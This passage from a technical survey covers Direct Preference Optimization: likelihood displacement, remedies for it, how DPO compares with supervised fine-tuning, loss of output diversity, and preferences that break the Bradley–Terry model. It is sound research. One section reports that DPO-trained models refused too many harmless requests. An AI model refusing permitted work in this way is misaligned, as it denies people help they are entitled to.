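
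*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and uses it to explain why chosen and rejected responses both become less probable and why models repeat the same phrases. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies the effect in logistic regression with fixed features, which is simple enough to solve. It finds that the downward push makes prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most.

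The example includes only the downward push on the rejected response, C. DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If that response is B, the changes proportional to probability cancel exactly, so B's score rises by 1, C's falls by 1, A's stays the same, and B's probability increases to 0.56. Squeezing can lower the chosen response's probability only where the two pushes do not cancel. In long responses they usually don't, because the two texts share a context only up to the first token at which they differ. After that point, the downward push acts in contexts where the chosen response provides no upward push, and shared parameters can carry the effect over to the chosen response.

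Razin and colleagues' single-token results help test the two explanations, which predict that the probability will move to different places. OLMo-1B gave "No" a probability of 0.85 before DPO, so pushing down "Never" should have squeezed probability into "No". Instead, "No" fell to 0.01 and "Yes" rose, as the embedding explanation predicts. Squeezing is more plausible for long responses written by people or other models, because the most probable continuation is often neither of the two in the pair.

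*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks well below the chosen ones. DPO's weight on a pair is meant to shrink as the policy learns that pair, but the paper finds that the weight often still pushes the rejected response down too hard. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the push on easy negatives is not reduced at all.

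The fall often comes late. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that the chosen response's log-probability first rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected one's declined throughout. Yan and colleagues saw the same sequence in a small network with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the data and gained the probability that the others lost. Yan and colleagues argue that the problem is milder when the model itself has generated both responses, because the rejected one then starts with a higher probability and takes longer to collapse. Such on-policy data do not always prevent the problem, however, since Razin and colleagues' most damaging result used them.

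### When refusal training reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more of them. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, each model generated two responses, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

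Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on test prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain these falls.

The models refused so often at the start that more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. Training on such a pair resembles training to prefer "No" over "Never": it lowers the probability of the rejected refusal, and the probability of the preferred refusal falls too. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, which suggests that the effect did not depend on the reward model scoring the weaker refusal in each pair higher. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal.

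These results come from models released in 2024. Displacement still occurs in newer work, but refusals do not always collapse. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained eight families of base models, including Qwen-3 and OLMo-3, first on ordinary instructions and then on a published set of safety preferences. They tracked the likelihood of the chosen responses on Gemma-2, and it fell sharply under DPO. Yet averaged over all the models, DPO was among the best methods at resisting harmful requests. Its faults were the opposite of those in Razin and colleagues' experiment, as the DPO-trained models refused too many harmless requests and the quality of their answers declined.

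The two studies probably got different results because their preference pairs differed. Cherednichenko and Klypa used an existing dataset built to contrast safer and less safe responses, whereas most of Razin and colleagues' pairs contained no such contrast. The chosen responses lost probability in both studies. That probability seems to have shifted to other refusals in Cherednichenko and Klypa's study, but it shifted to harmful answers in Razin and colleagues'.

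### When displacement is harmless

A fall in a chosen response's probability can be correct. In the toy case at β = 0.5, for example, the optimal policy lowers B's probability and raises C's. A chosen response was only preferred to one alternative, so its probability need not always rise.

Exact wording matters less in long responses, too. A good long answer has many paraphrases, and a model can move probability from one to the others without getting worse. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability per token, on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback's test set. It was 19.0 after ordinary DPO and 4.5 after their modified version, DPO-Shift. At those perplexities, a 100-token response is about 10⁶³ times less probable under DPO than under DPO-Shift. But the same version of DPO-Shift did no better than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored by GPT-4o.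 With Llama-3-8B it scored 6.44 against DPO's 6.51, and with Qwen2-7B both methods scored 6.875.

Razin and colleagues draw the same conclusion from DPO's results in general instruction following, where displacement is common but models still improve. Displacement is most dangerous when a small change of direction reverses an answer's meaning, as between refusing and complying, and when most pairs contrast two answers of the same kind.

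Reports also differ in what they count as displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO as tending to drive the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses to zero. *ACPO* (2026), which studies vision-language models, reports that DPO's chosen reward rose and then fell to about +2, while the rejected reward reached −25. Because the chosen reward was still positive, the chosen responses were still more probable than under the reference model. They had lost some of their earlier gains, which isn't displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

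### Comparing the remedies

The DPO loss does not change when the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount. One kind of remedy makes the loss increase when this happens, and another removes the preference pairs that cause it. The last column shows what happens if both log-probabilities fall d nats below their reference values.

| Training | What changes | Effect of a shared fall |
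|---|---|---|
| DPO | nothing | loss unchanged |
| Added SFT term | subtracts λ log π(y_w\|x) from the loss | loss rises by λd |
| DPO-Shift | multiplies the rejected log-ratio by f, between 0 and 1 | margin shrinks by β(1 − f)d |
| Suan | penalises both log-ratios for moving away from zero | penalty grows |
| Filtering by CHES | drops pairs of similar responses | loss unchanged |

An SFT term keeps raising the probability of the chosen response even after the sigmoid weight on DPO's gradient has become small. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals. However, it trains the model to imitate the chosen responses however good the alternatives are, so the minimum of the combined loss is generally no longer π*. Yan and colleagues also recommend an SFT term, but warn that too much regularisation takes the model away from learning preferences.

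DPO-Shift pushes down the rejected response less strongly than DPO does. Yang and colleagues prove that, after one step, this raises the chosen response relative to DPO whenever g_w · g_l is positive on average, but usually reduces the margin. They tried 16 schedules for f on each of two models. Seven beat DPO on MT-Bench with Llama-3-8B and three with Qwen2-7B, mostly with f close to 1. At f = 0.5 both models did clearly worse than with DPO. They also report that DPO-Shift won direct comparisons with DPO when f was close to 1, but the judge saw the dataset's own answer and took closeness to it into account, which favours a method designed to stay near the chosen responses.

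With f = 1.05, Llama-3-8B soon produced unreadable text. This happened because, as the table shows, lowering both responses' log-probabilities equally increases the margin when f exceeds 1, so training can lower the loss by making both responses ever less probable. Values below 1 avoid this but invalidate part of DPO's derivation, because the β log Z(x) terms cancel only if both log-ratios have the same coefficient.

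*ACPO* found that DPO-Shift only partly stopped the decline in the chosen reward, which levelled off at about half the value reached with ACPO's own method. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, varies the weight on the rejected response according to prior estimates of reward. For example, if two responses score 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1, it makes little sense to push down the second as if it were bad. Lan's method improved results on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks.

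Suan penalises drift directly. On Gemma-2 it avoided the sharp fall in the likelihood of chosen responses. Across the tested models it resisted harmful requests almost as well as DPO, with fewer unnecessary refusals and better answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa also removed the reference model from the preference term, so the improvement can't be credited to the penalty alone.

Weakening the downward push on rejected responses may harm generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of the DPO gradient and finds that this push influences behaviour on unfamiliar inputs later in training. The paper suggests that this influence may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

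Razin and colleagues tried filtering the training pairs, which leaves the loss unchanged. They kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, and refusal rates rose more than with an added SFT term. The discarded pairs disproportionately contained two refusals or two non-refusals. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many different models caused no displacement, which suggests that collecting more varied pairs may be better than discarding most of the existing ones.

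*REAL* (2024) instead attributes the benefit of filtering to label noise, since people and models mislabel similar pairs more often. It found that training on dissimilar pairs aligned models better, in experiments on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Label noise may well matter in ordinary datasets, but it can't explain the single-token experiments, where the only label was correct by construction.

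Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering discards useful information. Their method, ComPO, trains in the usual way on pairs whose responses clearly differ. For the remaining, difficult pairs, it makes small random changes to the model's weights, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, which DPO's loss does not guarantee, and combines the results into an update. ComPO improved on existing methods for several model families, including Qwen3 and Gemma-3. However, it identifies difficult pairs by how close the two responses' likelihoods are, which is not the same as a high CHES score.

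Some developers already select pairs for contrast, using quality scores rather than embeddings. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating several responses to each prompt for the Japanese LLM-jp-4 models and keeping a helpfulness pair only if a judge's scores differed by at least 2 points out of 10. For safety data, the required gap was 1 point out of 5. Two refusals scored 5 and 4 would meet that requirement, so such a rule does not by itself exclude the pairs that caused the harm in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

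## How the DPO policy differs from a maximum-likelihood fit of the data

Rafailov and colleagues use an example at the start of the DPO paper to explain why imitating text is not enough. If half of people believe a misconception, a language model should know about it but should not state it in half of its answers. A maximum-likelihood fit of what people write repeats the misconception as often as people write it. DPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses alone are also maximum-likelihood methods, but these methods maximise the likelihood of different things, so they lead to different policies even with unlimited data.

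### Three likelihoods

| Method | Loss on one pair | What the method makes as probable as possible |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on all responses | −log π(y_w\|x) − log π(y_l\|x) | both texts |
| SFT on chosen responses | −log π(y_w\|x) | the chosen text |
| DPO | −log σ(m) | the label, given both texts |

DPO takes the two responses as given and predicts only which of them won. A policy can therefore explain the labels well while making the chosen texts improbable, as happens in likelihood displacement. SFT on the chosen responses would penalise such a policy heavily. (There are further variants. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, maximise a marginal likelihood of the preferred text, which they estimate from both responses in the pair.)

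Suppose half of the reference model's answers contain the misconception and half contain the truth. A developer samples two answers independently for each pair, and when the two differ, labellers prefer the truth 90% of the time. With unlimited data, SFT on all responses leaves the misconception at 50%, and SFT on the chosen responses reduces it to 30%. DPO reduces it to 10% at β = 1 and to about one answer in 3.5 billion at β = 0.1.

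The example depends on the labellers knowing better than the public. If they chose the misconception half the time, all three methods would leave it at 50%. If they chose it 55% of the time, DPO at β = 0.1 would produce a model that states it in 88% of its answers.

### The distribution of chosen responses

The 30% comes from a general formula. Draw two responses independently from the reference and ask a labeller to choose between them. A given response y can end up as the chosen one in two equally likely ways: it comes first and wins, or it comes second and wins. The distribution of chosen responses is therefore

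π_w(y) = 2π_ref(y) E[σ(r(y) − r(y′))], with y′ sampled from π_ref.

The expectation is the average win rate of y against the reference. For C in the toy case, it is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.798. Doubling this and multiplying by C's reference probability of 0.1 gives 0.160.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all responses (the reference) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
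| SFT on chosen responses | 0.471 | 0.369 | 0.160 | 0.69 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.06 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | 2.00 |

A win rate cannot exceed 1, so SFT on the chosen responses can at most double a response's probability, however much better that response is than the others. SFT on the best of N sampled responses can raise it at most N-fold. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in two by repeated doubling would take at least 19 rounds of sampling, labelling and fine-tuning.

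DPO multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z. This factor has no fixed bound, except that the resulting probability cannot exceed 1. For C, the factor is 3.43 at β = 1, compared with 1.60 for SFT on the chosen responses.

When reward gaps are small, SFT on the chosen responses approximates DPO with β = 2, twenty times the default of 0.1. Near zero, σ(z) is approximately 1/2 + z/4, so SFT multiplies each reference probability by about 1 + (r − r̄)/2, where r̄ is the average reward under the reference. The KL-regularised optimum for β = 2 applies nearly the same factor. In the toy case, the gaps are large enough for the SFT policy to differ visibly from this optimum, which is 0.439, 0.362 and 0.199.

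The SFT result also depends on how the developer collected the pairs. Suppose labellers see each of the three possible pairs equally often, whatever the reference probabilities. The chosen response is then A 12.9% of the time, B 33.3% and C 53.7%, and SFT on the chosen responses copies those shares. The minimum of the DPO loss does not change. SFT therefore gives C more probability than DPO does at β = 1, because the SFT loss has no reference model to keep C near its original 10%.

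When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. This brings the reference policy closer to the distribution that produced the data, but it also counts the preference labels twice. In the toy case, running DPO at β = 1 from the chosen-response distribution gives C a probability of 0.444 instead of 0.343.

### DPO in terms of chosen and rejected distributions

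Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, express the DPO policy through the data alone, without mentioning rewards. Write π_l for the distribution of rejected responses. Their Theorem 4.3 is

π_DPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) (π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/β).

DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. It does not make a stock phrase more likely if the phrase appears equally often in both, whereas SFT on the chosen responses would train the model to produce it.

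The theorem assumes that the chosen and rejected response in each pair are independent draws from π_w and π_l. Given that, the proof is short. Pairs with y chosen and y′ rejected occur with probability π_w(y)π_l(y′), and pairs with the labels reversed occur with probability π_w(y′)π_l(y). The log-odds of y winning are therefore

log(π_w(y)/π_l(y)) − log(π_w(y′)/π_l(y′)).

DPO matches its margins to the log-odds of the labels, so its implicit reward must be log(π_w/π_l), up to a constant. Pan and colleagues stress that the theorem does not need the Bradley–Terry model. People's underlying preferences need not follow that model, but the independence assumption implies that the labels do, because it makes their log-odds a difference between two scores.

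DPO and SFT on the chosen responses give the same policy, π_w, if the rejected responses come from the reference and β = 1, because π_ref then cancels π_l. This agreement depends on both conditions. Suppose the chosen responses come from a better writer, who answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the rejected ones come from the reference. At β = 1, DPO matches the writer's probabilities exactly. At β = 0.1, it answers C 99.9% of the time, because C has the highest ratio of chosen to rejected probability.

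This qualifies a conclusion that Pan and colleagues draw from the theorem, that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. The writer's average reward is 1, and the policy at β = 0.1 reaches almost 2. DPO can do better than the average chosen response by concentrating on what distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, but it cannot produce answers that neither the reference nor the data contain.

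### How good is the independence assumption?

The chosen and rejected responses are plausibly independent if one model writes all the chosen ones and another writes all the rejected ones. They are not independent if labellers compare two samples from the same model, because whether a response is chosen depends on the response it is compared with.

In the toy case, with both responses drawn from the reference, π_w is (0.471, 0.369, 0.160) and π_l is (0.729, 0.231, 0.040). The formula gives a reward gap of 0.91 between B and A and 0.90 between C and B, but both true gaps are 1. The error arises because the formula treats chosen and rejected responses as independent. If they were, C would beat A 6.1 times for each loss, but in the actual data it does so 7.4 times. DPO is fitted to the actual pairs, so its minimum has the correct gaps. At β = 1, the formula predicts a policy of (0.307, 0.380,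 0.312), while the actual policy is (0.279, 0.379, 0.343).

The error is small here but grows with the gaps between rewards. When both responses come from the reference, π_w/π_l equals w/(1 − w), where w is a response's average win rate. The formula therefore replaces the log-odds of each comparison with the log-odds of an average. The two agree when the gaps are small, but the formula compresses large gaps. If the toy rewards were 0, 10 and 20, it would give gaps of 1.95 and 1.85 instead of 10 and 10.

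The special case has the same limitation. When both responses in a labelled pair are sampled from π_ref, the rejected responses do not follow π_ref, because they are worse than average. DPO at β = 1 then moves further from π_ref than SFT on the chosen responses does, as the table of policies shows.

### When the rejected responses come from the current policy

Pan and colleagues also study an online version of DPO. The chosen responses are fixed in advance, and the policy in training generates a fresh rejected response at each step. Their Theorem 4.5 shows that, for small β, this is approximately gradient descent on

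−E[log π(y_w|x)] + (β/2) KL(π‖π_ref),

which is SFT on the chosen responses with a weak KL penalty.

While margins are small, every pair has a weight of about one half, so the term that raises the probability of the chosen response is an ordinary SFT step. The term that lowers the probability of the rejected response averages ∇log π over the policy's own samples, and this average is zero for any policy because its probabilities sum to one. The penalty comes from the small differences between the weights. When margins are large, the weights are no longer close to one half and the approximation fails.

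To test the result, Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model both ways, on prompts from two public datasets, Open Assistant 2 and UltraFeedback. The two methods scored within 2 points of each other on five benchmarks per dataset. Online DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, by up to 1.8 points, so the rejected responses may still have helped a little.

### Which half of the pair matters more?

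In further experiments, Pan and colleagues varied the quality of one response in each pair while holding the other fixed. They collected five responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model ranked them. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test. The model scored 12.7% before DPO.

| Pairs from UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Best chosen, worst rejected | 36.5% |
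| Best chosen, low rejected | 34.5% |
| Best chosen, medium rejected | 34.2% |
| Best chosen, high rejected | 33.6% |
| High chosen, worst rejected | 30.9% |
| Medium chosen, worst rejected | 26.7% |
| Low chosen, worst rejected | 25.8% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response across the same range of ranks made a difference of only 2.9 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that performance does not vary consistently with the quality of the rejected responses. That holds for Open Assistant 2, but on UltraFeedback each drop in the quality of the rejected responses improved results on three of the five benchmarks, including this one, so the effect is probably real but small.

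Improving the chosen responses usually also widens the gap between them and the rejected ones. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and swapped only the rejected ones. Widening the gap this way added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in another. When they held the gap roughly constant and improved the chosen responses, the gains were 8.7 and 7.1 points. Per unit of the reward model's score, improving the chosen responses added 2.3 to 4.0 points, and widening the gap added 0.3 to 0.9.

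Theorem 4.3 does not fully explain these results. Each prompt contributes one pair, so for that prompt π_w and π_l do not overlap and their ratio is either infinite or zero, which is the same problem as with unanimous labels. The model must therefore learn from patterns shared across prompts. The original derivation does not explain the results either, because in it any sufficiently broad set of pairs leads to the same policy. The most likely reason is coverage, since a dataset whose best responses are mediocre has no comparisons involving excellent responses, and the model has to extrapolate how good they are.

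A final experiment supports this interpretation. Replacing 10% of the data with pairs that used the model's own responses raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

### DPO as density estimation

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues connect the likelihood of labels with the likelihood of text. Dividing the Bradley–Terry strengths e^r by their sum turns them into a probability distribution,

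p*(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(y′),

which Dumoulin and colleagues call the annotator's implicit preference distribution. In the toy case it is 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. They prove that a reward model trained on enough comparisons recovers log p* up to a constant. Fitting labels is therefore also a way to estimate a distribution over texts, although nobody has written texts with those frequencies.

A policy can learn p* directly if log π takes the place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss. This is DPO with β = 1 and no reference model. With the reference included, the minimum becomes

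π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p*(y)^(1/β),

a product of what the reference considers probable and what the annotator prefers, the latter sharpened when β is below 1. It is the KL-regularised optimum in different notation. To check it, Dumoulin and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic preferences over a single number, and the trained distributions matched the formula at β = 1, 4 and 16.

They also show that the same labels permit another reading. If annotators judge responses relative to the reference, rewarding only what improves on it, then DPO exactly recovers the distribution they have in mind. The two readings can't be distinguished from labels, because both predict the same choices. Whether DPO "distorts" people's preferences therefore depends partly on what one takes those preferences to describe.

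p* on its own is a poor target for language. A gibberish string with a reward 20 below that of a good answer has a strength about 500 million times smaller, but there are far more than 500 million gibberish strings, so together they could receive most of the probability. The reference model prevents this by giving each of them an extremely low probability.

Length causes a related problem. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of at least 30 tokens, then used its probabilities as the preference strengths of a simulated annotator. The annotator preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time, although the model almost never writes short ones. Each extra token lowers a text's probability, so any single long sentence is improbable even when long sentences are typical. Normalising the probabilities for length reduced the 97% to 5%.

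### DPO as ratio estimation

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, avoid normalised distributions altogether. Since the ratios between a policy's probabilities determine the whole policy, it is enough to match two ratios:

R_data = P(y_l preferred to y_w) / P(y_w preferred to y_l),

R_π = [π(y_l|x) π_ref(y_w|x) / (π(y_w|x) π_ref(y_l|x))]^β = e^(−m).

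For C over B in the toy case, R_data is 0.37, and the policy matches it when the margin is 1.

Statisticians have many losses for estimating a ratio. A large family of them measures the error with a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function h and its tangent line:

h(R_data) − h(R_π) − h′(R_π)(R_data − R_π).

R_data is unknown for any single pair, since a label shows only who won. But a pair and its reversed copy appear in the data in exactly the proportion R_data, which allows Kim and colleagues to replace the unknown term with an average over labels. The resulting loss, which they call Bregman Preference Optimization (BPO), is

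E[h′(R_π)R_π − h(R_π) − h′(1/R_π)].

With h(R) = [R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)]/2 it simplifies to log(1 + e^(−m)), the DPO loss.

Unlike the hinge and squared losses, every BPO loss with a strictly convex, smooth h has the same optimal policy as DPO if the model is flexible enough. These losses differ in how they weight pairs during training, and some do not saturate. For example, h(R) = R log R − R gives the loss e^(−m) − m, whose downward slope never falls below 1. With split labels, this loss has the same equilibrium margin as DPO. With unanimous labels, the loss decreases without bound, and the margin grows much faster than DPO's.

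The choice of loss affected results when Kim and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data. Their preferred version of BPO beat the dataset's chosen responses in 57.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 48.5% for DPO. Its answers were also more varied, with an average entropy of 3.01 versus 2.80.

### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer to a question and 40% prefer another, and the reference model is indifferent between them.

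| Method | Share of answers that follow the majority |
|---|---|
| SFT on all responses | 50% |
| SFT on chosen responses | 55% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 60% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 69% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 98.3% |

(SFT on the chosen responses gives 55% and not 60% because half of the pairs contain the same answer twice. If the developer discards those pairs, it gives 60%.)

The DPO figures follow from the equilibrium odds, which at β = 0.1 are 1.5 to the tenth power, or 58 to 1. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the result for both RLHF and DPO, so the loss of diversity comes from their shared objective, not from DPO's shortcut. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the policy would give the answer preferred by even a 52% majority 99.97% of the time.

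Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form preference collapse. They emphasise that it occurs even with a perfect reward model. It therefore differs from the overfitting that unanimous labels cause, and more labels would not prevent it.

Whether this amplification is a fault depends on why people disagree. Rafailov and colleagues wanted it in the case of the misconception. Slocum and colleagues also see a use for it when disagreement is random error, because it then removes the noise, as a majority vote would. In the Anthropic dataset they used, labellers disagreed on 37% of pairs, and much of that disagreement may be noise. But on questions of taste or politics, amplification leaves a 40% minority almost entirely unrepresented. These cases can't be told apart from the labels, because a 60/40 split looks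 the same whether everyone shares one view and makes mistakes or two groups firmly hold opposite views.

Fitting a single preference distribution to pooled labels can also produce a compromise that no annotator likes, rather than the majority's preference. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated this with two annotators, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot coffee. The model fitted to their pooled labels produced lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator liked.

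### Separating diversity from the reference

The constant β weights both parts of the KL penalty, the entropy and the probability under the reference. Slocum and colleagues give each its own constant in a method called Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which maximises

E[r(x, y)] + αH(π) + βE[log π_ref(y|x)].

The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref^(β/α) exp(r/α), and setting α = β recovers RLHF and DPO. At α = 1, the policy weights preferences in proportion to their popularity, whatever the value of β. For the toy prompt with β = 0.1, this gives probabilities of 0.103, 0.261 and 0.636, whereas DPO would almost always answer C.

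Xiao and colleagues drop the reference and keep only the entropy term with a weight of 1, which makes p* the optimum. For language, they restrict the method to responses that resemble natural text, which excludes gibberish as the reference did. For Llama-2-7B, they measured a KL divergence between the trained policy and the reward model's preferences of 2.23 with standard RLHF and 1.57 with their method.

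SPL improved on DPO where variety is useful. It outperformed DPO by 10% on the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, with 128 attempts allowed per problem. DPO did best on easy and medium problems because it concentrates on the answer most likely to be right. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declines when α is large, and they recommend setting α between β and 1.

SPL did worse in a later paper, *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026). It produced the least diverse output of the methods compared on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on that model and a smaller one, its quality was below that of the untrained model. The paper attributes this instability to separating the two terms, which removes the joint constraint that the KL divergence provides.

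### Measured losses of diversity and calibration

Real training never reaches the theoretical optimum, so the size of the effect has to be measured. The BPO experiments allow a direct comparison of two of the three estimates, because their DPO run started from a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses. DPO lowered the average entropy from 3.51 to 2.80.

Slocum and colleagues measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence in its answers matches its accuracy. On two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU, a Mistral-7B model was clearly less well calibrated after DPO than after SFT alone. The theory predicts this, because a policy that assigns 98% probability to an answer that 60% of people prefer will be overconfident whenever the majority is wrong.

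*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO reduced the diversity of stories more than SFT or the reinforcement learning that followed. The study had two generations of the open OLMo models write 50 stories for each of 53 prompts at every stage of training.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a different pattern in the newer Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

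| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

In the Think version, which reasons at length before answering, SFT caused nearly all of the loss of diversity. Its training examples came from only two other models, and a maximum-likelihood fit can be no more varied than the text it is fitted to. The Instruct version used examples from more sources, which left DPO more diversity to remove. DPO also removed a larger share of the remaining diversity in Instruct (37%) than in Think (about 11%), so the difference in sources is only part of the explanation. The two versions also used different preference pairs, so these figures do not isolate the effect of DPO's loss function.

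Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on tasks where a program can check the answers, counting only correct ones. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so the models had mostly narrowed the range of their good answers. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained. In story writing, where no answer is simply wrong, both versions ended with 63% less variety than the pretrained model, although a judge model preferred their stories more than 97% of the time.

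## When preferences or the model break the derivation's assumptions

The proof that DPO reaches the KL-regularised optimum assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy can take any form. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, and more labels do not help when one fails. Preferences that violate Bradley–Terry harm DPO and RLHF equally, but a policy with too few degrees of freedom can harm DPO alone, and training on perfect data can then make the policy worse. A 2026 paper argues that the optimal policy must also give chosen responses more probability than rejected ones, but the running example contradicts this.

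### Preferences that no reward can explain

If each response has a reward, the log-odds of a preference are the difference between two rewards, and around any three responses these differences cancel. Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences depart from this rule. Writing f(y1, y2) for the log-odds that people prefer y1 to y2, they define the curl of three responses as

f(y1, y2) + f(y2, y3) + f(y3, y1),

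and the triangle-curl I as the average of its square over random prompts and triples of responses. (Squaring stops positive and negative curls from cancelling.) If the curl is zero everywhere, the rewards are easy to construct. Pick any response y0 and give every response y the reward f(y, y0). The difference between the rewards of y and y′ is then f(y, y′), as Bradley–Terry requires.

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 70% to 30%. Each log-odds is 0.85, so the curl, which is their sum around the cycle, is 2.54. Pooled labels can form such a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank the responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

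Preferences can also break the rule without forming a cycle. If people prefer B to A, C to B and C to A, each 73% of the time, the order is clearly C, B, A. But under Bradley–Terry, the first two rates imply that people prefer C to A 88% of the time, so the curl is 1.

When the three pairs in the cycle appear equally often, DPO's loss is lowest when the policy equals the reference. At a margin of zero, the labels for A against B push A's implicit reward up by 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the labels for A against C push it down by the same amount. The pushes on B and C cancel in the same way, and because the loss is convex in the rewards, this point is its minimum. Every prediction there is 50% and the loss is 0.693, whereas a model that could predict each pair separately would predict 70% and reach a loss of 0.611.

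Wills and colleagues bound this excess loss from above by two terms. One measures how well the model can approximate the best available rewards, and the other is I/24. The logistic loss has a curvature of at most 1/4, so an error of e in the log-odds adds at most e²/8 to the loss. The part of the log-odds that no reward can express has a mean square of I/3, so it adds at most I/24 on average. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is also at least δ²I/6.

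For the cycle, the upper bound is much tighter than the lower bound. Wills and colleagues draw responses independently, so with three equally common responses, a third of pairs contain the same response twice and only two in nine triples contain all three. This gives I = 1.44 and an average excess loss of 0.055, compared with an upper bound of 0.060 and, with δ just below 0.3, a lower bound of 0.021.

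For ReLU networks, Wills and colleagues show that making the network wider and deeper drives the approximation term to zero but leaves I/24 unchanged. The lower bound confirms that some loss remains, at least when the network's scores are clipped to a fixed range and no preference is close to unanimous.

The policy that minimises the loss does not always rank responses most accurately, either. Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as how often a policy raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference, with half credit for no change. In the cycle, staying at the reference scores 50%. A policy that raised A most and C least would rank both A against B and B against C correctly and score 57%. Their theorem that minimising the loss maximises this accuracy applies only to predictors that can treat every pair separately.

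A reward model in RLHF has the same limit because it also gives each response a single score. Trained on the cycle, it would score A, B and C equally, and the best policy would then be the reference policy. Wills and colleagues note that their criterion covers any method that compares responses by the difference in their scores. In a perfect cycle, no response is better overall than the others, so keeping the reference policy is reasonable even though it predicts the labels badly.

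When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fit also depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Suppose the cycle's data contain ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair. The fit then predicts that 67% of people prefer A to B and places C halfway between them, so it predicts that 59% prefer A to C, although 70% actually prefer C to A.

### A policy that cannot express the true reward

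A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its implicit rewards cover only a small subset of all reward functions. Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as a projection onto that subset. When the true reward lies outside it, DPO picks the reward function in the subset whose predicted preferences are closest to those of the true reward. Which preferences the policy gets wrong then depends on how often each pair was compared.

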